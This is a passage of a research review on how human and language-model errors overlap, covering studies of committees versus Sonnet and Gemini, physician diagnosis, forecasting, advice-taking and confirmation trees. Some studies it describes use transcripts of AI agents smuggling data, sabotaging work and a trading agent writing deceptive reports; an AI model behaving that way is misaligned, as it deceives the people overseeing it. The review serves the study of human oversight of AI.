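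Missing information can also easily mislead both people and models. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, asked people and models which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred, without showing them the earlier conversation. In one example, the preferred reply ended with a question about a film, which looked out of place without the earlier messages. Two models rejected that reply, while three people chose it but reported only middling confidence.

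Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. Shi and colleagues describe a transcript in which an AI agent smuggled out data. The model correctly detected this, but the reference answer was that the agent was innocent. The label seems to record whether the agent's sabotage succeeded rather than whether its behaviour was suspicious. If a person and a model both classified this agent as suspicious, they would be counted as sharing an error.

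A few wrong labels can make errors appear to overlap much more than they do. If a person and a model are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no task, and their errors are independent, the true phi between their errors is zero. But if 5% of the reference answers are wrong, researchers will record both as wrong on 5% of cases, compared with 2% by chance, and calculate a phi of 0.25. Shi and colleagues accepted datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate, so label errors on this scale could have affected some of their results.

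Models also learn from text that people wrote, and often from people's ratings of their answers. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, point out that a model trained on medical writing may learn the same rules of thumb that mislead doctors. This is plausible, but the effect of such training is hard to separate from the effect of difficult cases. None of the comparisons below measures how much of the overlap comes from training.

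### Why errors diverge

Some causes of human error have no equivalent in a language model. In a survey of 6,695 physicians that Amoei and colleagues cite, those with burnout or fatigue reported more major errors. Doctors also give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. A language model doesn't get tired, but its accuracy can change with the order of the clinical facts, and it may give different answers to the same question. It may also invent a reference or accept an unsafe premise in the question. There is little reason to expect doctors to be tired on the same cases where the order of the facts misleads the model.

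Amoei and colleagues warn against assuming that errors with the same name occur on the same cases. Doctors and models both "anchor", for example, but a doctor may fixate on a first impression of the patient, while a model may give too much weight to whatever comes first in the prompt. Both could anchor often and still rarely misdiagnose the same patient.

### The largest comparison so far

Shi and colleagues compared people with two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 3,957 items from eight datasets, chosen to resemble the work of checking AI systems. Among other things, participants judged whether an AI was being deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and whether statements about different cultures were true. The 416 participants, recruited through Prolific, gave 35,613 judgements in July and August 2026, some of them with AI help. Three people answered each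 item without help, and the researchers took their most common answer as the "committee" verdict.

Committees were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. The table compares how often both were wrong on the same item with the rate expected from these accuracies if their errors were independent.

| | Observed | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% | 40.8% |
| Only the committee right | 12.7% | 21.7% |
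| Only Sonnet right | 15.5% | 24.5% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 13.0% |

Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, and committees were right on 36.7% of those. If the errors were independent, committees would have been right on 62.5% of them, the same as their overall accuracy. Someone who always knew which to believe would score 78.0%, well above either alone but below the 87.0% that independent errors would allow.

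On Shi and colleagues' 3,163 test items, the correlation (phi) between errors was 0.41 for people and models and 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini. Committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although they were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall. Using a second model in place of a person is therefore a poor way to estimate how much a human check could add.

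The size of the overlap depends heavily on the task. The next table gives phi for the six larger datasets, calculated from the accuracies that Shi and colleagues report for the test items. The same calculation for all eight datasets together gives their published figure of 0.41.

| Task | Committee right | Sonnet right | Only committee right | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should a household robot refuse this task? | 84.7% | 78.3% | 10.0% | 0.56 |
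| Which statements about a culture are true? | 71.0% | 72.8% | 10.9% | 0.42 |
| Is this AI's message deceptive? | 46.9% | 46.6% | 14.9% | 0.41 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 39.9% | 49.2% | 11.3% | 0.37 |
| Factual questions that need a search | 80.4% | 81.2% | 10.0% | 0.33 |
| Which reply did the user prefer? | 46.1% | 53.4% | 17.0% | 0.18 |

The remaining datasets, with 58 and 106 test items, had a phi near zero, though these estimates are noisy. Overlap is therefore common but varies too much for researchers to use one value in every simulation. It also occurs within most of the tasks, so it doesn't come just from combining easy datasets with hard ones.

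Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which models often failed. They tried candidate tasks on a model and kept only those on which it scored below 70%. This excluded, for example, a test of finding hidden backdoors in code, on which the model scored 95.8%. People could have been right and the model wrong on at most 4.2% of that test's items. The 12.7% is therefore a poor guide to ordinary work in which a model seldom errs.

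The study also measured committees, whereas advice experiments usually give advice to individuals. Voting cancels out some careless mistakes, which have little to do with how difficult a question is for a model. On the questions about cultures, single raters were right 60.2% of the time and committees 71.0%. Phi with Sonnet works out at about 0.32 for single raters and 0.42 for committees. A simulation of advice to one person should probably aim for less overlap in errors than the study found for committees.

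### Smaller overlap with lower human accuracy

An earlier study by some of the same researchers found fewer cases where people could correct the model. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on questions about science, long texts, facts and deception. On the test items, human committees were right 49.9% of the time and the model 68.9%. The committee was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items.

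People and models appear to have shared fewer of their errors in this study than in the later one, even though the person was right and the model wrong in a smaller share of cases (8.9% against 12.7%). That share was smaller mainly because people were right less often and the model was wrong less often. At these rates, independent errors would have produced a share of 15.5% (0.499 × 0.311). The reported shares imply a phi of about 0.29.

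Both studies recruited participants through Prolific rather than from the professions whose questions they answered. Xu and colleagues caution that experts might differ from the model in other ways, particularly on graduate-level science.

### Diagnosis and mammography

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) compared qualified physicians with five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They took 40,762 sets of diagnoses for 2,133 written cases from an online platform for doctors and gave the models the same cases. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses, and the models left out the correct one in 34% to 54% of cases.

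When a model missed the correct diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, usually in first place. Zöller and colleagues present this as evidence of complementarity, and it does show that physicians could correct many of the models' misses. But physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, so they did much worse than usual on the cases a model missed. The figures imply a correlation (phi) of roughly 0.3 between physician and model errors.

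The next table puts the three studies side by side.

| Study | People right overall | Right when the model was wrong | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, committees with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 0.39 |
| Xu and colleagues, committees with GPT-5-mini | 49.9% | about 29% | about 0.29 |
| Zöller and colleagues, single physicians | 51% | 30–38% | about 0.3 |

Phi for Sonnet is 0.39 here because it covers all 3,957 items rather than just the test items.

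Physicians and models also tended to make different errors. When a physician and a model both ranked a wrong diagnosis first, they were less likely to have chosen the same one than two models that were both wrong.

The platform's editors picked the physicians' cases partly for their educational value and may have left out routine patients and very rare diseases, so the cases weren't a random sample of medical practice. Amoei and colleagues propose a paired-error audit, in which a hospital counts these joint errors on its own cases, but they know of no published example that compares unaided clinicians with a fixed language model.

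Earlier research had suggested that the errors of people and machines overlap only partly. According to later researchers' summaries, Steyvers and colleagues (2022) modelled when a person and an AI together would do better than several people or several models, and found that this depended on how different their errors were. In screening mammography, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI. Amoei and colleagues cite this as a partly shared blind spot. The finding is a reason not to test a screening aid only on errors that a careful radiologist would easily catch.

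### Forecasts, and the attempt to prompt overlap away

A forecast can be nearly right, so researchers measure its error as a distance from the truth. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found that the correlation between people's forecasting errors and GPT-5's was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social-science survey experiments.

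The first figure doesn't show that people and GPT-5 made almost identical forecasts, because on yes-or-no questions both forecasters' errors include the same outcome, which is either 0 or 1. Suppose two people make independent random guesses around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about events that happen half the time. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.96 (0.25 / 0.26), because the outcomes vary so much more than the guesses. The forecasting figure therefore can't be compared with a phi of 0.3 or 0.4, and it doesn't mean that GPT-5 had nothing to add.

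Byun and Wilder also tested whether prompts could make the model's errors more useful to people. Asking GPT-5 to predict and correct human errors raised the ForecastBench correlation to 0.995. Asking it to reason as a contrarian lowered that correlation to 0.50 and the one on the survey experiments from 0.22 to −0.34, the only negative correlation among 12 combinations of prompt and task.

The contrarian prompt also made GPT-5 worse at predicting the survey experiments, raising its mean squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351. But combining its forecasts with people's gave a slightly smaller error with the prompt (0.00490) than without it (0.00510). Both errors were only slightly below the 0.00524 of the best forecast from people's answers alone.

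Byun and Wilder wanted a negative correlation for a mathematical reason. Someone who knows exactly how a model's forecasts relate to their own and to the truth can benefit from any new information in them, even if the errors are positively correlated. But people often don't know how good the model is on a new task. If they can at least assume that its forecasts have some minimum relationship with the truth, and that its errors are not positively correlated with their own, they can give its forecasts a small weight and be sure of improving their own on average. With a positive correlation, this guarantee holds only if the model is informative enough, or the person's own forecasts poor enough, to make up for the shared errors.

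### Where the differences are useful

The pattern of disagreements is more useful to a designer than a single correlation. Shi and colleagues found that committees and Sonnet disagreed in opposite directions on honest and deceptive reports by an AI trading agent that had received insider tips. On honest reports, only the committees were right in 31 cases and only Sonnet was right in two. On deceptive reports, only Sonnet was right in four cases, and there were none in which only the committees were right.

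Much of this difference arises because Sonnet is more likely than people to call a report deceptive. That helps its accuracy on deceptive reports and hurts it on honest ones, so people's advantage depends on how many of the dataset's reports are honest. A simulation that made the same number of errors but spread them evenly between honest and deceptive reports would be quite different from Sonnet.

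In the household robot tasks, people's refusals reflect both caution and better judgement. On one set of unsafe tasks, human committees correctly refused 48 that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that the committees accepted. The committees were also too cautious, wrongly refusing 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet wrongly refused only one that they accepted. Compared with Gemini, the committees still did better on unsafe tasks (20 to 8) and not noticeably worse on safe ones (13 to 14), so they seem to have recognised some dangers that Gemini missed.

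On the cultural questions, a user who knew how many statements were usually true could have spotted many of Sonnet's errors without knowing anything about the culture. Each question had several statements to mark true or false, and 1,141 of the 1,227 questions had exactly one true statement. When Sonnet marked more than one as true, committees won 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet won 23. When it marked exactly one, committees won 20 and Sonnet won 133.

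Xu and colleagues found that people and GPT-5-mini did well on tasks requiring different kinds of knowledge. In factual research, people did well on questions that a single search could answer, while the model was good at linking several facts. In conversations with a potentially harmful AI, people noticed social manipulation, while the model detected technical threats. When an AI agent might be sabotaging its work, people recognised the signs of everyday fraud, but the model was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations.

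These patterns are plausible but may not carry over to other tasks or models. Shi and colleagues turned them into written rules and had GPT-5.4-mini use them to decide whether a person or the AI should answer each question. Averaged over the eight datasets, this was about one percentage point less accurate than always using the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Methods based on confidence did little better. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, even the best confidence-based rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below whichever was better, the person or the AI.

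People and models therefore make usefully different errors, but these researchers couldn't reliably tell in advance whose answer to use. Participants in an advice study face the same difficulty. Choosing between their own answer and the adviser's is much easier when a scripted adviser makes only obvious mistakes than it was with Sonnet or Gemini.

### Models that see the user's answer

All the overlaps so far come from people and models working separately. When a chatbot knows what the user thinks before it answers, its errors can depend on who is asking. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025, and its results appeared in a journal in 2026. In one group the AI gave its opinion first, while in the other the doctors worked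 alone and then pasted the case and their answers into the chat.

The model was instructed to complete its own analysis before considering the doctor's answers. After reading the transcripts, the researchers suspected that it wasn't doing so. They sampled 58 cases, half in which the model answered first and half in which it answered second, and checked whether its list of diagnoses included all three that a doctor gave for the same case. It did in 48% of cases when the model answered second and 3% when it answered first. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

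The comparison is small and the researchers hadn't planned it, but the difference in diagnoses is large, at about 14 cases out of 29 against one. The comparison measures repetition of the doctor's diagnoses rather than shared error, because the model listed five diagnoses and could repeat all three of the doctor's and still add the correct one. Doctors who consulted the model second also improved, from an average score of 75% on their own to 82%. Still, each diagnosis repeated from the doctor's list took a place that might have gone to one the doctor had missed.

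If the model tends to repeat what it reads, its accuracy will depend on the participant's, like that of the contingent adviser in the previous section. Testing the model alone won't reveal this, and replayed advice can't reproduce it because recordings don't react to the participant. GPT-4 is old by now, and newer models may be better at following an instruction to work independently, but researchers who use a live chatbot should check whether participants' answers are reaching it.

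People's errors also move towards the model's once they see its suggestions. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided committees were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet missed. Committees of raters who had seen Sonnet's three most likely answers, in random order, were right on 20.6%. A different form of help, from Gemini, was associated with a similar drop, from 36.2% to 21.8%. The researchers can't show that they assigned raters to these conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. But anyone measuring natural overlap has to record people's answers before showing them the advice.

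### Does overlap grow as models improve?

A model can become more accurate but less useful as a partner. In the earlier example, the participant is right on 70% of cases and the adviser on 80%, with independent errors. If a new version of the adviser fixes errors on 10% of cases, all of which the participant got right, its accuracy rises to 90%. But the participant can now correct it on only 4% of cases instead of 14%, and phi rises from 0 to 0.22. Amoei and colleagues call this kind of change "complementarity drift". They describe it as a risk but do not measure how often it happens.

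Comparisons between models provide some evidence that stronger models' errors overlap more with people's. The weakest of the five models that Zöller and colleagues tested missed 54% of the correct diagnoses, and physicians caught 38% of these. The strongest missed 34%, and physicians caught 30% of these. Adding physicians' diagnoses also helped the strongest model least.

Phi was nearly the same for both models, at about 0.3, which reveals a problem with using it as a design target. If people are right on a share h of cases and the model on a share m, then

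share of the model's errors on which people are right = h − phi × √(h(1 − h)) × √(m / (1 − m))

The last term grows quickly as the model becomes more accurate. If phi is 0.3, someone who is right on 51% of cases would be right on about 37% of the errors of a 46% accurate model, 30% of the errors of a 66% accurate model, and only 6% of the errors of a 90% accurate model. A researcher who takes a phi of 0.3 from a study of a mediocre model and applies it to a very accurate adviser will give participants almost no chance to correct the adviser.

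Shi and colleagues also tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the same items. Committees were right on 52% of Qwen's errors about cultures and 40% of Sonnet's. The figures were 60% and 46% for household robots, and 27% and 28% for deceptive messages. Committees caught a smaller share of Sonnet's errors than of Qwen's on five of the eight datasets. This fits the idea that stronger models err mainly on cases that people also find hard, but the two models come from different companies and differ in more than ability. A proper test would compare successive versions of one model on the same items, with the same human answers.

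Such a test would need very accurate labels. If a model is really right on 97% of yes-or-no cases and 5% of the reference answers are wrong, about 63% of its recorded errors are correct answers to mislabelled cases. People who also give the correct answer will seem to share those errors. Wrong labels could therefore make the overlap between model and human errors appear to grow as models improve, even if their real errors overlap no more than before.

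## How the pattern of errors changes advice-taking and study results

An adviser that makes mistakes on the same cases as people can change a study's results in two ways. People may take its advice more or less readily than they would from an equally accurate adviser with different errors. Even if they take advice just as readily, the person and adviser together will score differently because they have fewer chances to correct each other. One effect can raise the score while the other lowers it.

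### Three advisers with the same accuracy

*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) tested how the placement of errors affects advice-taking. The study used three yes-or-no tasks: judging from a photo whether someone is over 21, predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime within two years, and predicting whether a speed dater wants to see their date again. For each task, about 100 people answered the same 50 cases without help, to find out which cases people get wrong. They averaged 72% accuracy on the photos and 59% on each of the other two tasks.

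The researchers then built the advisers by reversing some of the right answers. The human-like adviser was wrong on the cases people most often got wrong, the opposite adviser was wrong on the cases people most often got right, and the random adviser could be wrong on any case. Each adviser came in two versions, one as accurate as a majority vote of the people in the pilot (60% to 76%, depending on the task) and one that was right 84% of the time.

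The main experiment had 596 participants, who each worked with one adviser and answered every case before and after seeing its advice. After each of the first 25 cases, they learned whether they and the adviser had been right. They got no feedback on the other 25, but earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

| | Human-like | Random | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
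| Adviser disagreed with the first answer | 26% | 44% | 57% |
| Participants took opposing advice | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Share of all answers changed to match the advice | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Took opposing advice that was right | 47% | 37% | 36% |
| Took opposing advice that was wrong | 34% | 21% | 12% |

Participants were much more willing to take opposing advice from the human-like adviser than from the opposite adviser. But the opposite adviser gave opposing advice more than twice as often, so it changed more of their answers overall.

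The placement of errors mattered almost as much as their number. After adjusting for the task and the half of the session, participants followed advice that contradicted their own answer about 15 percentage points more often with the human-like adviser than with the opposite one. They followed such advice 18 points more often when an adviser was 84% accurate than when they had its less accurate version. Participants also thought the human-like adviser was about six percentage points more accurate than the opposite one, although the two were equally accurate and participants had received feedback on 25 cases. They rated it more useful and, above all, more predictable.

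The last two rows of the table, calculated from the paper's regression, show the uptake of right and wrong advice separately. People took more of the human-like adviser's right advice than of the opposite adviser's, but also nearly three times as much of its wrong advice. The regression suggests that similarity affects how well people tell good advice from bad, although Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that their results don't show this. The gap between the uptake of right and wrong advice was 13 points with the human-like adviser and nearly twice that with the opposite one, whose gap was also significantly larger than the random adviser's. This is to be expected, since the opposite adviser made mistakes that almost anyone could spot.

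Participants were slightly more accurate with the opposite adviser than with the human-like one, though the difference was only just statistically significant. Based on a rough reconstruction from the published averages, accuracy improved by about 9.5 percentage points with the opposite adviser and 6.5 with the human-like one. Someone who always knew when to follow the advice would have scored about 98% with the opposite adviser and 82% with the human-like one. Participants therefore improved more with the opposite adviser but achieved a much smaller share of the improvement it made possible.

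Grgić-Hlača and colleagues caution that real systems may differ less sharply than these advisers did. That is certainly true of the opposite adviser, whose errors had a correlation (phi) of about −0.33 with participants' errors in the same reconstruction, whereas most of the real models in the previous section had positive correlations. The human-like adviser is less artificial than it looks. Its phi is only about 0.4, because people differ in which hard cases they get wrong, and the figure for language models and individual physicians is roughly 0.3. A script that places errors at random may well resemble a real model less than this adviser did.

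### Reputation, or the cases themselves?

People may have taken more advice from the human-like adviser because they had a higher opinion of it, but they could also have trusted both advisers equally and still done so, because the two contradicted them on different cases. The human-like adviser was right on easy cases, where people who make a mistake have often just overlooked something and may notice it once the adviser disagrees. The opposite adviser was right on hard cases, where a participant who disagreed shared a common mistake and might see no reason to give it up. When the opposite adviser was wrong, it contradicted people on questions that seemed obvious to them.

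The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the advisers gave different advice in both halves of the session. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of observed accuracy by varying the adviser's early record and then showing everyone the same predictions.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing reputation alone. The researchers showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to a branching diagram with seven. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Everyone bid on the same diagrams, and nobody saw the results until the end.

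More failures lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. People bid an average of 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. If errors that a person would never make do extra damage to an AI's reputation, that extra damage was small in this experiment.

The average bid could hide a more specific reaction, though. Someone who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams might sensibly bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, leaving the average almost unchanged. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones. Buying access to a tool is also different from giving up one's own answer when the tool disagrees. The experiment weakens the case for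 reputation as the main explanation, but doesn't rule it out.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind strange errors if they can tell when to expect them. They propose an experiment that varies how easy the pattern of errors is to notice.

### Errors that people can learn to expect

*Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier experiment that varied how easily participants could learn when an adviser was wrong. In an online game about an assembly line, an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Participants could not judge the objects themselves. They could accept Marvin's verdict, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that supplied the correct answer but paid nothing. They could therefore make money only by learning when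 Marvin was wrong.

In the simplest version, Marvin was wrong whenever an object had two particular features, such as being small and round, and right about everything else. Participants gradually worked out this rule. One of them learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and realised only after several more losses that colour was irrelevant. Participants earned less when the rule had two parts, for example when Marvin was wrong about red squares and also about small circles. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more features.

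Bansal and colleagues then made the rule less reliable. In two conditions, Marvin was wrong about either 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and never wrong about the others. The share of participants who made the best choice still rose towards 100% during the session. In a third condition, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, and the share stayed close to one half.

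The payments may explain part of this failure. Accepting a verdict gained 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 if he was wrong, so it was profitable on average only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. In the third condition, he was right about 85% of the objects outside the rule. Accepting those verdicts therefore earned an average of one cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when the rule was perfectly reliable, so participants who had worked out the rule had little to gain from using it. The samples were also small (25 people per condition), and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter, which probably made learning look easier than it was.

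Still, the experiment shows that an adviser's accuracy doesn't determine how useful it is, because people can work around errors they have learned to expect. Whether errors are predictable is a separate question from whether they overlap with people's own. Participants in the game couldn't share Marvin's errors because they had no opinions of their own, while a real adviser might err on the cases people find hardest and still be predictable. The simulated meal planner of Buçinca and colleagues always made the same kind of mistake, so participants had a pattern to look for. If researchers assign errors to cases at random, participants have no pattern to learn, however long the session lasts.

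### The same behaviour, a different result

Suppose now that the pattern of errors has no effect on how people take advice. As in the earlier joint error table, a participant is right on 70% of cases and the adviser on 80%. When the adviser contradicts the participant, the participant accepts 60% of the advice that is right and 30% of the advice that is wrong. When the adviser agrees, the participant keeps their answer. Their accuracy with advice is then

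accuracy alone + 0.6 × (share of cases on which only the adviser is right) − 0.3 × (share on which only the participant is right)

With independent errors, these shares are 24% and 14%, and the result is 0.70 + 0.144 − 0.042 = 80.2%. If both are wrong on 18% of cases, the shares fall to 12% and 2%, and the result is 0.70 + 0.072 − 0.006 = 76.6%.

| | Independent errors | 18% joint errors |
|---|---|---|
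| Accuracy with advice | 80.2% | 76.6% |
| Compared with the participant alone | +10.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Compared with the adviser alone | +0.2 points | −3.4 points |
| Overreliance, counting all wrong advice | 51% | 93% |
| Overreliance, counting only wrong advice that contradicts the participant | 30% | 30% |
| Underreliance, counting all right advice | 12% | 6% |

Although participants behaved identically in both cases, a study with independent errors would find slight complementarity, while a study with 18% joint errors would find that people do worse with the AI than the AI does alone. The second result might lead researchers to recommend removing people from the process.

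Each additional percentage point of joint errors takes one point from the cases where only the adviser is right and one from those where only the participant is right. This lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, the difference between the rates at which participants accept right advice (0.6) and wrong advice (0.3). Overlap lowers accuracy most for people who are good at telling right advice from wrong, because it leaves them fewer disagreements to settle. It doesn't affect the accuracy of someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often.

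In this example, complementarity disappears once joint errors exceed about 6.7% of cases, barely more than the 6% that independent errors produce. At a phi of 0.3, similar to that for physicians and language models, joint errors would be about 11.5% and accuracy with advice about 78.5%. A small increase in joint errors can reverse the result because the participant's final accuracy is very close to the adviser's. With a much weaker adviser, the same drop of 3.6 points might not reverse the result, but it would still make the advice look less useful than with independent errors.

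The change in overreliance is larger, because the usual measure includes mistakes that the participant had already made before seeing the advice. With independent errors, the adviser is wrong on 20% of cases. The participant has already made the same mistake on 6% and accepts the adviser's mistake on another 4.2%, so overreliance is 10.2 / 20, or 51%. When both are wrong on 18% of cases, overreliance is 18.6 / 20, or 93%, which a reader comparing the two studies might take to mean that the second group barely evaluated the advice.

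Both effects may operate at once. Suppose the same participant took advice at the rates that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found for the random adviser, accepting 37% of right and 21% of wrong advice. They would score 75.9% with independent errors and 74.0% with 18% joint errors. At the higher rates found for the human-like adviser (47% and 34%), they would score 75.0% with the same joint errors, recovering about half of the accuracy lost to the overlap.

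### Asking a second person

Independence matters even more when a second person settles disagreements between the first person and the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (April 2026) tests this arrangement, called a hybrid confirmation tree, against ordinary AI advice. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on problems from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews, the tree was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than people who received AI advice.

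The paper also contains a mathematical model of both methods. If people are right on a share h of cases and the AI on a share m, the model takes both to be right on h × m of them. The second person is right with probability h whenever there is a tie to break. This gives

accuracy of the tree = hm + h(1 − m)h + (1 − h)mh

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right, the second covers cases where only the person is right, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right. The model of ordinary advice uses the same products but replaces the tie-breaker with the rates at which people accept right and wrong advice. The authors say they assumed independence for simplicity.

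The comparison between the two methods doesn't depend on this assumption, because the researchers ran the tree on answers that people and AI systems had actually given to the same cases, including whatever overlap existed. Their pooled figures also show how far the data depart from the model. The AI was right on 77% of cases. People disagreed with it on 34% of cases, made up of 21% where it was right and 13% where it was wrong. This implies that people were right on about 69% of cases and that both were wrong on about 10%, compared with 7% if their errors had been independent.

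The tie-breakers' results show more clearly that the cases that misled the AI often misled the second person too. Under the model, tie-breakers should have been right about 69% of the time, whoever had made the mistake. They were right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person was right.

The table applies the model's formulas to these averages, then replaces the model's assumptions with the observed overlap and tie-breaking rates. In both rows, people accept correct opposing advice 34% of the time and reject incorrect opposing advice 80%, as they did in the pooled data.

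| | Confirmation tree | Person with AI advice | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming independence | 80.6% | 73.9% | 77% |
| Using the observed overlap | 77.0% | 73.5% | 77% |

This calculation is rough because it averages over very different datasets. It suggests that the assumption nearly doubles the tree's advantage over ordinary advice, from 3.5 to 6.6 points, and makes the tree look clearly better than the AI alone, although the two were actually about equal.

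The model correctly predicted which method would win in 37 of 41 comparisons, which the paper presents as a close match between theory and data. This is a lenient test because, in the calculation above, independence changed the size of the tree's lead over ordinary advice but not which method won.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), much of the same team, had already relaxed the assumption in a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*. They used Cohen's kappa to allow for people and machines agreeing more often than their accuracies alone would imply. They found that when people's answers overlap strongly with the machine's, the tree can't beat both the machine and a majority vote of three people, whatever their accuracies. In all six datasets they analysed, people and machines agreed more than chance would predict, and the tree beat the majority vote by 2.3 to 10.4 points but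 lost to the machine alone. Replacing one of three human voters with a machine probably helped mainly because the machine was more accurate than the average person in every dataset. In five of the six, people's answers also overlapped more with one another's than with the machine's.

A second check is even weaker when the checker can see the AI's answers. Xu and colleagues looked at 122 low-confidence questions, where human judgement seemed most necessary, and the model got 76 of them wrong. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain that could have been due to chance.

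### Mistaking agreement for confirmation

Agreement between a person and an adviser is good evidence that they are right only if they don't tend to make the same mistakes. In the example where the person is 70% accurate and the adviser 80%, independent errors mean that they agree on 62% of cases and are right on 90% of those (0.56 / 0.62). If both are wrong on 18% of cases, they agree on 86% and are right on only 79% of those (0.68 / 0.86), slightly below the adviser's overall accuracy. A participant who becomes 90% confident whenever the adviser agrees would therefore be well calibrated in a study with independent errors but overconfident in one with this much overlap.

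Treating two overlapping opinions as separate evidence is a mistake that psychologists and economists call correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses how it affects people who receive AI advice.

One example is a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect it in 70% of patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. If only one of them assesses a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it, because healthy people are so much more common. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 83.1%.

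Even a little overlap between the doctor's and the AI's errors makes their agreement much weaker evidence of disease. If the AI repeats the doctor's finding for one patient in ten and judges the rest independently, its detection and false-alarm rates are still 70% and 1%. But the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged by both rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%, and a patient with two flags has only a 32% chance of having the disease. If the AI repeats the doctor's finding half the time, the chance is 11%. A doctor who neglects the correlation would believe it was 83% in both cases.

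Amin and colleagues' main model concerns numerical estimates. The person and the AI each average a set of clues about an unknown quantity, and some of the clues are the same. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Precision is one divided by the variance of an estimate's error, so a better source has a higher precision. The model uses three precisions: τ₀ for what everybody knows beforehand, τ_H for the person's clues and τ_A for the AI's. Someone who treats the AI's estimate as entirely new information weights it too heavily, and their average squared error is

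1 / T + 2λτ_A / T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the error the person would make if all the AI's clues were new. The second is the extra error caused by the overlap, both because the AI has less to add and because the person counts the shared clues twice.

Suppose all three precisions are 1 and the person already has 80% of the AI's clues. Without the AI, their average squared error is 0.50. Someone who correctly allowed for the overlap could use the AI to reduce it to 0.47. Someone who ignores the overlap has an error of 0.51 but believes it is only 0.33, so the advice makes them slightly less accurate and much more confident.

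In this model, AI advice helps on average if λ is below one half. If λ is above one half, advice does harm unless the AI's precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), which is 1.2 in the example. As the overlap grows further, the person with advice can no longer beat both the person alone and the AI alone, however good the AI is. Advice could never make someone who used it perfectly worse off, so the harm comes entirely from how people use it.

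These thresholds cannot be compared directly with the error correlations measured for real models, because λ measures shared information rather than shared mistakes. The model also assumes that people know exactly how reliable both sources are and that their only mistake is to ignore the overlap. Participants in advice studies often give an adviser too little weight. In the ten datasets of *Beyond AI advice*, they accepted only 34% of correct advice that opposed their own view. Someone who discounts all advice would be less likely to be misled by the AI's estimate, although agreement could still make them too confident.

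There is some evidence that people treat shared errors as confirmation. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from several AIs. Overall, teams missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct answer from an AI, but this rose to 64.5% when one AI had confirmed a team's wrong answer. Teams abandoned a right answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when the AIs agreed on the wrong answer. Questions that both a team and an AI get wrong are probably harder, so the false confirmation may not account for the whole increase. A study whose adviser seldom shares participants' mistakes would give them few chances to be misled in this way.

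### Which findings depend most on the pattern of errors

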